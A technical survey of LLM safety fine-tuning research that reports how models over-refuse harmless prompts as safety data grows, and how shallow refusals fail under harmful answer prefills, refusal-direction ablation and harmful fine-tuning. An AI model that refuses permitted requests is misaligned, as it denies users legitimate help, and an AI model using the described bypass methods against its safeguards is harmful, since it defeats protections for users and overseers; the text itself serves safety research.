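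Without safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples lowered the average harmfulness score, which a separate model assigned on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding 500 to 1,000, about 2 to 5 percent of the training mixture, lowered it substantially.

The model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9 percent of the mixture, refused more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2 percent without safety examples and 77.1 percent with 2,000. A developer who measured only harmfulness and general ability would have missed these refusals.

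Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts like those in XSTest. Another of their experiments showed that superficial features, such as whether a prompt is phrased as a question or an instruction, can affect correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained on the same requests rewritten as instructions.

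*Llama 2* (2023) reports the same tendency in Meta's models, which made more false refusals as the developers increased the share of safety data.

Newer tests mostly gave similar results. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples improved safety less and less while noticeably increasing refusals of XSTest's safe prompts. *DataRx* (2026) describes training three chat models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, on school math problems mixed with safety data. Better safety generally came with more over-refusal. The choice of safety dataset also made a large difference. With one dataset, a few examples greatly reduced successful attacks, but adding more sometimes increased them again.

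The increase can be small when the mixture is otherwise well balanced. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only slightly more over-refusal with 1,000 safety examples than with 100. Leaving out harmless examples had a far larger effect, raising over-refusal to as much as 54.7 percent. Attacks succeeded 1.3 to 2.0 percent of the time without these examples, compared with 4.0 to 7.3 percent with them.

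*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that the wording of the safety answers matters too. The experiment separated two parts of a typical refusal, the statement that the model won't help and the reasons for not helping. It then trained Llama 3.1 8B on one part or both, using different numbers of examples:

| Safety examples | Refusal statement only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
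| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

*Share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered.*

When models were trained on bare refusal statements, the share of harmless prompts they complied with fell steadily to 16 percent at 2,048 examples. With reasons alone, it stayed above 70 percent as the number of examples quadrupled. All of these models complied with at most 6 percent of the harmful prompts. Reasons plausibly work better because a model has to attend to the request to give a fitting one, whereas bare refusals are nearly identical and a model can learn to produce them from a few warning words. Some of the advantage of reasons may come from the measurement, because a model that lectures the user without explicitly declining is harder to count as refusing.

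### Tülu 3's XSTest scores

These experiments cover SFT alone, while released checkpoints show what happens afterward. Tülu 3's XSTest scores improved after SFT at both model sizes:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, accuracy | 90.4% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| 8B, wrong responses out of 450 | 43 | 34 | 30 |
| 70B, accuracy | 91.1% | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| 70B, wrong responses out of 450 | 40 | 23 | 34 |

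The accuracy combines safe and unsafe prompts, so it gives only an upper limit on over-refusal. If the 8B model refused every unsafe prompt after SFT, all 43 mistakes were refusals of safe prompts, or 17 percent of the 250 safe prompts. By the same reasoning, the final 8B model refused at most 12 percent. For the 70B model, the limit falls from 16 to 9 percent during DPO and then rises to 14 percent during RLVR.

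Most of the improvement probably came from answering more safe prompts. The models became less likely to refuse harmful requests on most of Tülu 3's other safety tests, so they are unlikely to have become much better at refusing XSTest's unsafe prompts. Still, the whole improvement in the 8B model was about 13 prompts.

### Where Olmo 3 gains and loses its false refusals

Ettinger and colleagues give separate results for WildJailbreak prompts that use the elaborate framing of an attack but ask for nothing harmful. The table below compares refusals of these prompts with refusals of disguised harmful ones.

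| Model | Stage | Disguised harmless requests refused | Disguised harmful requests refused | XSTest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | SFT | 11.9% | 80.9% | 91.3% |
| | DPO | 3.6% | 72.5% | 93.1% |
| | Final | 2.0% | 69.1% | 93.2% |
| Instruct 32B | SFT | 13.1% | 83.5% | 93.0% |
| | DPO | 0.4% | 51.5% | 95.1% |
| | Final | 1.2% | 60.5% | 93.1% |
| Think 7B | SFT | 0.9% | 23.4% | 91.6% |
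| | DPO | 1.5% | 27.5% | 91.6% |
| | Final | 1.2% | 39.0% | 90.9% |
| Think 32B | SFT | 0.8% | 17.6% | 93.0% |
| | DPO | 0.4% | 17.5% | 92.1% |
| | Shorter reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 25.6% | 93.9% |
| | Longer reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 71.7% | 91.8% |

The Instruct models start from the Think SFT checkpoints, which refused about 1 percent of the disguised harmless requests. Instruct SFT raised this to 12 or 13 percent, so the over-refusal appeared at that stage. Refusals of disguised harmful requests rose by more.

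DPO then removed most of the false refusals. The judge that rated the preference data used the same kind of criteria as Tülu 3's judge, so a refusal of a harmless request would usually become the rejected answer. Training against these refusals probably also explains why the 32B model's refusal rate on disguised harmful requests fell by 32 points.

Reinforcement learning, the final stage, can either increase or reduce false refusals. It changed the Instruct models' false-refusal rates by less than two points, but a longer run raised the 32B Think model's rate from near zero to 7.7 percent while the model learned to refuse far more harmful requests.

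XSTest accuracy hardly reflects any of these changes. K2-V2 70B Instruct, one of the comparison models, is an extreme case. It scored 87.9 percent on XSTest but answered only 5.7 percent of the disguised harmless requests. It refused almost anything that looked like an attack but correctly handled most short questions containing alarming words.

Results from other projects also suggest that SFT contributes to over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares checkpoints from several model families and finds that the instruction tuning that lowers attack success also raises over-refusal. The base models that Nguyen and colleagues trained refused more of XSTest's safe prompts after SFT than before it.

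Preference optimization has a less uniform effect. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained to refuse in Hausa refused 40.5 percent of harmless prompts after SFT on the project's gold-standard data. DPO reduced this to 11 percent, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The paper attributes these results to DPO's comparison of a preferred refusal with a rejected compliant answer, but this comparison explains the continued refusal of harmful prompts better than the drop in false refusals.

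Cherednichenko and Klypa, by contrast, found that DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers made over-refusal worse. The content of the pairs may explain the difference. *How I Aligned Your Model* builds pairs for harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the chosen one and an unnecessary refusal as the rejected one. These pairs directly penalize unnecessary refusals, whereas training only on pairs for harmful prompts does not reward the model for answering.

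### Answering requests that look harmful

Developers can also correct over-refusal during SFT by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with ordinary answers. CoCoNot, one of Tülu 3's safety datasets, contains requests that a model should decline and a contrast set of similar requests that it should answer. Lambert and colleagues found that such contrastive prompts helped keep Tülu 3 from refusing safe requests.

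WildJailbreak extends the idea to disguised requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the dataset, which has about 262,000 examples of four types:

| | Harmful, with refusals | Harmless, with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Disguised requests | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain harmless prompts, such as a question about how to eliminate bacteria from raw sushi, to resemble harmful ones in vocabulary or subject. GPT-4 and an open model, Mixtral 8×7B, made the disguised prompts by rewriting plain ones with tactics collected from real users' attempts to get around refusals. Both harmless and harmful prompts went through this rewriting, so the disguise alone did not indicate whether a request was harmful.

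The team ran an ablation to test what each type contributes. They removed examples with refusals from a general instruction dataset of about 300,000 examples, added up to 200,000 from WildJailbreak, and fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on the result.

| Safety data added | Attacks that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
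| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Plain harmful only | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Disguised harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

Without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. Adding the harmless examples reduced the refusal rate to 1.6 percent and raised the attack success rate by only 1.5 points.

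The evidence from plain requests is much weaker. The model trained on harmful examples alone refused 10.0 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 8.8 percent for the model trained on the full mixture, a difference of three prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that all four types are necessary for balanced behavior, but the XSTest figures alone wouldn't support that.

They also differ from Bianchi and colleagues' result, in which only 2,000 safety examples caused exaggerated refusals on more than half of the safe prompts. The general data may explain the difference. A dataset of 300,000 varied instructions probably contains many innocent uses of words like "kill" and "shoot", which act as look-alikes, while 20,000 Alpaca instructions contain fewer. Few ordinary instructions resemble an elaborate attack, so general data would do little to prevent refusals of harmless requests that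 are disguised.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits this explanation. It describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model only on disguised harmful prompts. The model then refused 74–84 percent of disguised harmless prompts, up from 20–22 percent, and 32–36 percent of plain harmless ones, up from 4.5 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both. Control runs indicated that the harmful prompts, not fine-tuning in general, caused the increase.

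Training only on refusals can quickly make a model refuse almost every request. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three of five models refused more than 80 percent of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Adding helpful examples restored much of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but the best proportion depended on the model. With 95 percent helpful examples, the Arabic model ALLaM refused 92.4 percent of harmful requests and 17.7 percent of harmless ones. Fanar, another Arabic model, refused 79.0 percent of harmful requests and 8.6 percent of harmless ones at the same proportion.

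The choice of harmless examples matters as well as their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for the cues in harmful training prompts that models learn to associate with refusing. Its method is to extract these cues and write harmless requests around them. In a test on Llama 2, adding general Alpaca instructions to the safety data sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while adding the requests written around the cues kept such refusals much lower and still improved safety.

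Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can also be effective with few examples. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combines 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples aimed at reducing over-refusal. The best balance came from 1,200 of each.

### Excess data or a shared direction

The number of safety examples doesn't by itself determine how often a model refuses harmless requests. More safety data increases over-refusal mainly when the added examples strengthen a misleading cue. Llama 3.1 8B answered 24 percent of XSTest's safe prompts after training on 1,024 bare refusals and 71 percent after training on the same number of explanations. The model trained on all four types of WildJailbreak data rarely refused harmless requests, although it had a hundred times as many safety examples as Bianchi and colleagues' largest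 set.

A competing explanation is that harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes activate the same refusal direction inside the model, so a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the other. Steering shows that this is possible. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions generally made models refuse requests they would otherwise accept, with a large effect in Llama and a smaller one in Gemma. Joad and colleagues found similar results.

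However, steering doesn't show that the direction causes the false refusals a model produces on its own. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tests this by measuring how far activations lie along a refusal direction. Harmful requests that the model refused were clearly separate from harmless ones that it answered. The harmless requests that it refused overlapped with the ones it answered, although they should have been close to the refused harmful ones if the same direction caused both kinds of refusal. Steering against the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent, so the direction did control many correct refusals.

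Where researchers measure the activation may explain part of this. Zhao and colleagues found that activations for wrongly refused requests resemble those for harmless requests at the end of the user's instruction, but resemble those for refused requests just before the answer. The direction also seems to contribute to some false refusals, because steering away from it removed about a third of them in Nguyen and colleagues' ORPO-trained Gemma model.

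*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies encoded requests, uses Zhao and colleagues' distinction to choose a remedy. If training has damaged a model's representation of harm, the model needs more or better safety data, but if the representation is sound and the model uses it badly, the connection between recognizing harm and refusing needs repair. Refusals of harmless requests seem closer to the second case. Training on harmless requests that look harmful, paired with answers, could be one way to repair the connection, because it teaches the model which requests not to refuse.

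The training results are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between false refusals and safety. If a model refused whenever a single internal quantity exceeded a threshold, raising the threshold would reduce false refusals but also let more harmful requests through, which is roughly what happened to the 32B Olmo Instruct model during DPO. In the WildJailbreak experiment, however, adding harmless examples nearly eliminated false refusals of disguised requests with very little loss of safety. A change of threshold could do that only if harmful and harmless requests were already well separated along that quantity; otherwise, training must have separated them.

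## Why refusals depend on the first few words of the answer

A model can recognize a harmful request and still comply. In most chat models, whether it refuses depends largely on the first few words of its answer, and those words vary very little across refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave harmful instructions to two chat models. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 1.1 7B began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to produce such an opening and changes little about what follows, which they call shallow safety alignment. Their models date from 2023 and early 2024, but later studies found much the same in newer models.

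### Base models after a refusal phrase

If refusal depends mostly on the first few words of the answer, a base model should look much safer once its answer starts with a refusal phrase. Qi and colleagues tested this on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse. They started the answer with such a phrase, let the base model write the rest, and had GPT-4 rate the result from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counted as harmful.

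| Opening | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

*Share of answers rated harmful.*

The chat versions, with no added opening, scored 0 and 2.1 percent. The base models came close to those scores with the longest phrase, despite having no safety training. An apology alone can still lead into a helpful answer, which may be why "I apologize" worked less well than "I apologize, but I cannot".

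Pretraining had evidently taught these models how to continue a refusal. That doesn't mean they will start one, although some base models do. As with other harm ratings, garbled answers count as safe.

### Measuring the difference token by token

The base-model results show that a new opening could make a model look safe, but not that safety training actually works this way. To check, Qi and colleagues compared chat and base models at every token of an answer. They used the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token $v$ is

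$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p$ comes from the chat model and $q$ from the base model. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the chat model puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at each position. At the start of the answer they are "I", which begins a refusal, and "Here", which begins a compliant answer. At a later position, in the middle of a harmful answer, they are "the" and "a":

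| Position | Token | Chat model | Base model | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "I" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.20) = 1.354 |
| First | "Here" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 × log(0.10 / 0.80) = −0.208 |
| Later | "the" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 × log(0.55 / 0.50) = 0.052 |
| Later | "a" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 × log(0.45 / 0.50) = −0.047 |

The divergence between the two models is 1.146 at the first position and 0.005 at the later one, so they would start an answer very differently but continue one almost identically.

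The measurement needed harmful answers, which chat models rarely write, so Qi and colleagues obtained them from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. They then gave both models the same answer, so that the comparison at each token used the same preceding text. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, with a divergence of about 1.8 early in the answer and 0.5 later.

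Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that the differences between base and fine-tuned models also fade over the course of answers to ordinary requests, so the pattern isn't unique to safety. A high divergence could reflect a change toward harmful text or away from it, because divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction.

Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by giving chat models beginnings of harmful answers, of different lengths, and having the models continue them. As the beginnings got longer, the share of harmful results rose quickly from near zero to more than half. By then, the models were past the point where they would normally refuse, and their training had given them little tendency to stop.

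### Why training changes mainly the opening

The chance of a harmful answer is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

If a base model begins with a compliant opening 80 percent of the time, and half of those answers turn out harmful, it gives a harmful answer 40 percent of the time. Training could reduce compliant openings to 0.1 percent without changing what follows them. The model would then give a harmful answer about once in 2,000 attempts, and an ordinary safety test would find almost nothing wrong. But when a compliant opening did appear, the rest of the answer would still be harmful half the time.

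Standard safety training does not discourage a model from making refusal depend on the first few words of its answer. Refusals written for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) start alike, and none begin to help with a crime and then turn back, because people don't naturally write such examples. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself writes. Once nearly all of its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, training has almost no chance to penalize what follows a compliant opening.

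A model also has less to learn from the later words of a refusal. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that base models assign to each successive token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed around 0.5 for both kinds of answer, which is high for prose, where many wordings are possible. Since the base model already assigns fairly high probability to the rest of a refusal once it has begun, the strongest training updates come from the tokens that start it.

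Preference optimization could reach further into the answer, because it can lower the probability of every token in a rejected harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of unsafe tokens 20 to 100 positions into an answer. The average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages, equivalent to dividing the probability by about 27 and about 8,000. How far safety training reaches into an answer therefore depends partly on the training method.

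### Training on answers that turn back

If refusals are shallow because training contains no recoveries, adding some should make them deeper. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They placed the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal and trained the model on the refusal alone, with the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

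Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, which gives text that switches from instructions to an apology in mid-sentence. Human annotators would be unlikely to write such text.

They applied this training to the finished Llama 2 7B Chat model. To preserve its other behavior, they also trained it on its own answers to harmless Alpaca instructions, with four times the weight of the safety examples. Afterward, the divergence from the base model was much higher late in harmful answers, and several kinds of attack succeeded less often:

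| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer already under way | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
| Automatically optimized text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst of many sampled answers, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| The same, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

*Share of harmful results. The range in the first row covers harmful beginnings of different lengths.*

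The first test closely resembles the training, so a large improvement on it is unsurprising. The other tests are more informative because the training included neither optimized text nor repeated sampling. Both make an answer more likely to start without a refusal, and a model that can switch to refusing partway through should do better in those cases.

The refusals used in recovery training came from the original model, so the training taught it little new about how to refuse, only that it should also do so in the middle of an answer. This supports the explanation that ordinary training leaves refusals shallow because it never demonstrates a recovery. Qi and colleagues could not test this explanation on a model trained from the beginning because Meta had not released its safety data and training pipeline.

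Recovery training had little effect on general ability. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Accuracy on school math fell from 25.5 to 25.2 percent, and scores on a broad set of reasoning tasks rose slightly. The recovery-trained model still lost its refusals when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful data.

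In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 2 9B model with the same kind of training. It refused 12.8 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 14.0 percent for the ordinary chat model, so the training did not increase over-refusal. But the protection weakened as the harmful beginning of the answer got longer. When that beginning was long, the ordinary model almost never refused and the recovery-trained model refused only about half the time. Training that covers the start of an answer seems to move the weak point later in the answer without removing it.

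### Protecting the first tokens during later fine-tuning

Shallow refusals may also be easy to lose in later training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's probabilities changed most there. A few training steps were enough to remove most of its refusals.

They therefore designed a fine-tuning objective that holds the first tokens close to the original chat model. It multiplies the usual gradient for the token $y_t$ at position $t$ by a weight:

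$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{chat}}$ is the original chat model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly fine-tuning is constrained at position $t$. The two models agree at the start of fine-tuning, so the weight is 1. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.1 from the sixth token on. If fine-tuning makes a token ten times as likely as it was, the weight at $\beta_t = 2$ drops to 0.02 and learning at that position almost stops. At $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.89.

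With this objective, harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful examples rose only from 1.5 to 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. Harmless training data gave a less dramatic result, but one that matters more to a developer adapting a model:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, protected | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
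|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School math | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

*Llama 2 7B Chat. Before fine-tuning, 1.5 percent of its answers were harmful.*

The protected model learned two of the tasks almost as well, but lost 4 points on math. In Gemma, fine-tuning on harmless data barely increased harmful answers with either objective, so the protection had little to prevent.

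These results suggest that refusals erode partly because models train on thousands of answers, such as summaries and database queries, that start immediately with the requested content. This training makes that kind of opening more likely in general. Reddy and colleagues suspected something similar when their filter removed many short, direct tasks from Tülu 3's data. The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why late safety text made a difference to the OLMo copies, which all went through the same later training.

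### What newer chat models show

Zhang and colleagues found shallow refusals in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families and in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most of these models refused nearly every harmful request when asked directly, but very few once a harmful answer had begun. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, kept refusing after longer harmful openings, but it refused much less often as the opening grew. The test counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared soon after the opening, so it missed models that changed course without saying so.

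Zhang and colleagues also found that models can still recognize harmful content partway through a harmful answer. When they inserted the marker tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of such an answer, well-aligned models usually refused. A simple classifier could also tell harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5 percent accuracy using the activations at the inserted tokens, but much less accurately using those at the last ordinary token.

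The model therefore still recognized the harm, which fits Zhao and colleagues' distinction between recognizing harm and refusing. Training had linked refusing to the start of a turn, much as it had linked talking like an AI to the chat format in Šekrst's OLMo experiments.

While Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote its answer, Bach and colleagues lowered the probability of every token that the base model favored more strongly than the chat model did. The success rate of harmful beginnings fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. This suggests that the chat model continues harmful answers because its probabilities for later tokens stay close to the base model's. Strangely, the suppressed tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Scores on most general tests barely changed, but those tests call for short or multiple-choice answers, so they would reveal little about damage to longer text.

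Lyu and colleagues dispute that the problem is one of depth. They found that a model can produce harmful text even when it is well into a refusal, because it tends to continue whatever its latest words have begun. If so, lengthening refusals would not be enough, and a model would have to learn to recover at any point in its answer.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can delay the decision to refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether they do in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Four open models each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning for up to 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers from each piece. Answers that continued from the same piece of reasoning agreed much more closely than answers to the same prompt in general, which would not happen if the decision were already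 made before the reasoning began. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

The researchers then looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome was decided. They used 32 prompts per model on which the reasoning clearly determined the outcome, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and had the model complete it ten times. In a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger model R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused, and two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite results. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model also trained to imitate R1, which suggests that both models learned the association from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

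A model trained only to imitate reasoning may therefore refuse as shallowly as a chat model, except that its refusals depend on the first words of its reasoning instead of the first words of its answer. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about explicit safety rules, which might explain the difference. GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice as large, and Yamaguchi and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of its size from that of its training.

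Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They had four models trained on R1's output continue reasoning that a less safe model had begun. The average share of safe answers fell from 58 percent to 37 percent. Starting from a safer model's reasoning raised it to about 70 percent. Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model with different training, fell from 95 percent to 77 percent with the less safe beginnings and to 84 percent with the safer ones. Any unfamiliar beginning may make a model's answers somewhat less safe if the model is already safer than the one that wrote the beginning.

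Their remedy extends recovery training to reinforcement learning. In some training examples, the model had to continue from flawed reasoning, which was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to depart from that reasoning to get it. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without the flawed beginnings, safety scores rose by an average of 12.3 percent on plain harmful requests and 21.0 percent on disguised ones. Helpfulness on harmless requests that look harmful also rose, by 7.8 percent, and math performance was preserved. Qi and colleagues' examples taught the model only to recover from unsafe beginnings, while these also taught it to abandon unnecessary refusals. *AdvChain* (2025) applies the same idea to supervised fine-tuning, using examples in which the reasoning goes wrong and is then corrected.

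In models that reason before answering, refusals can also fail at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it throughout the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the tokens that close it. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Disabling the attention heads that most reduced the predicted chance of refusal, about 3 percent of the total, cut the success rate of attacks to below 10 percent.

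Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. However, the classifier learned from harmful requests that were refused and harmless ones that were answered, so it may partly detect harm. If so, the models detected harm throughout their reasoning, but this never led to an intention to refuse.

The written reasoning can also sustain a refusal by itself. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the R1-trained Llama model away from refusing. Steering reversed 39 percent of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, 70 percent when they removed it, and 94 percent when the model rewrote it under steering. A refusal in such a model depends on both its activations and the text it has already written. This may be why Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction worked less reliably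 in such models than in ordinary chat models.

Training on safety reasoning can spread the change over more of the output. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that the trained model diverges strongly from the original throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but only slightly on general ones. Nguyen and colleagues saw a comparable spread across layers. In two of their three reasoning-trained models, the refusal direction grew gradually instead of peaking in the middle layers.

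More reasoning doesn't always remove the dependence on a few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses each request and commits to a decision before it replies. The effect of safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. The reply therefore still depended on a few tokens, although these now came after the assessment.

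## How the refusal direction forms in OLMo 2 1B

Besides explaining their shallowness, the uniform openings of refusals may be one reason why a single direction inside a model can control refusal. Andrey Labunets argues this in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (August 2026), using evidence from OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI has released the model's checkpoints from several training stages, so Labunets could look for the stage at which a working refusal direction appears.

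### Five released checkpoints

Labunets compared the base model, the SFT checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint, the checkpoint after the first stage of reinforcement learning (RLVR), and the final Instruct model. For each checkpoint, Labunets used 60 harmful AdvBench prompts to compute a refusal direction at every layer, ablated that direction in the same checkpoint, and used WildGuard to count refusals before and after.

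The base model rarely refused, and ablation changed its refusal rate very little. The other four checkpoints refused nearly all prompts without ablation, and ablation suppressed many of those refusals. Their directions pointed almost the same way as the final model's. By this measure, OLMo 2 1B has a working refusal direction by the end of SFT and largely keeps it through later training. However, ablation had a much smaller effect on the SFT checkpoint than on the three later ones.

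Ablation is a poor test of a model that barely refuses, because it can only remove refusals the model already gives. If a base model refused 3 of 60 prompts, ablation could lower its refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points, even if the direction controlled all three refusals. Steering would be more informative, but Labunets reports no steering of the base model and acknowledges that the base model may have another refusal mechanism.

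Ablation can miss a direction's ability to induce refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the base model's direction hardly affected that model's own refusals. But when Du and colleagues added it to an SFT checkpoint trained from that base model, the checkpoint refused 85 percent of the test prompts, more than the base model did with the same steering. They suggest that SFT had made the model more inclined to refuse in general and that later preference training may have reduced this inclination. The same could be true of OLMo, in which case more of the SFT checkpoint's refusals would remain after one direction is ablated.

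### Why the checkpoints can't isolate a cause

Successive checkpoints differ in their training objective, data and number of updates. The larger effect of ablation from DPO onward could therefore come from comparing pairs of answers, from the prompts in those pairs, or from more training. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers could train two copies of the SFT checkpoint on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one with DPO and the other with SFT on the chosen answers alone.

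Another problem with the step from the base model to SFT is that OLMo 2 1B's released SFT model started from a different branch of the last pretraining stage, not from the main released base weights. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found this when they tried to reproduce the model's post-training for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

The two sets of weights are very different. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT on the main base model, the result was 4,955 units away from the Allen Institute's released SFT model, while two of their own runs that differed only in random seed were 42.6 units apart. In the weights they checked, the cosine between the released SFT model and the main base model was close to zero.

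If Labunets used the main base weights, as seems likely, the low similarity between the base model's refusal direction and the later ones means very little, because two networks can represent the same thing along different directions. Chang and colleagues compared refusal directions in models they had post-trained from separate pretraining runs on the same data. They found cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.03, even though each direction worked in its own model. This problem doesn't affect the low refusal rate of OLMo's base model, because Labunets measured it within one checkpoint.

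OLMo 3 7B, a newer model from the same institute, allows a better comparison. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared its base and Instruct versions. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later refusal direction was 0.155. This is low, but 95 percent of matched random directions gave a cosine below 0.070. Over 13 checkpoints from late pretraining, the base direction settled into its final form without moving closer to the later refusal direction.

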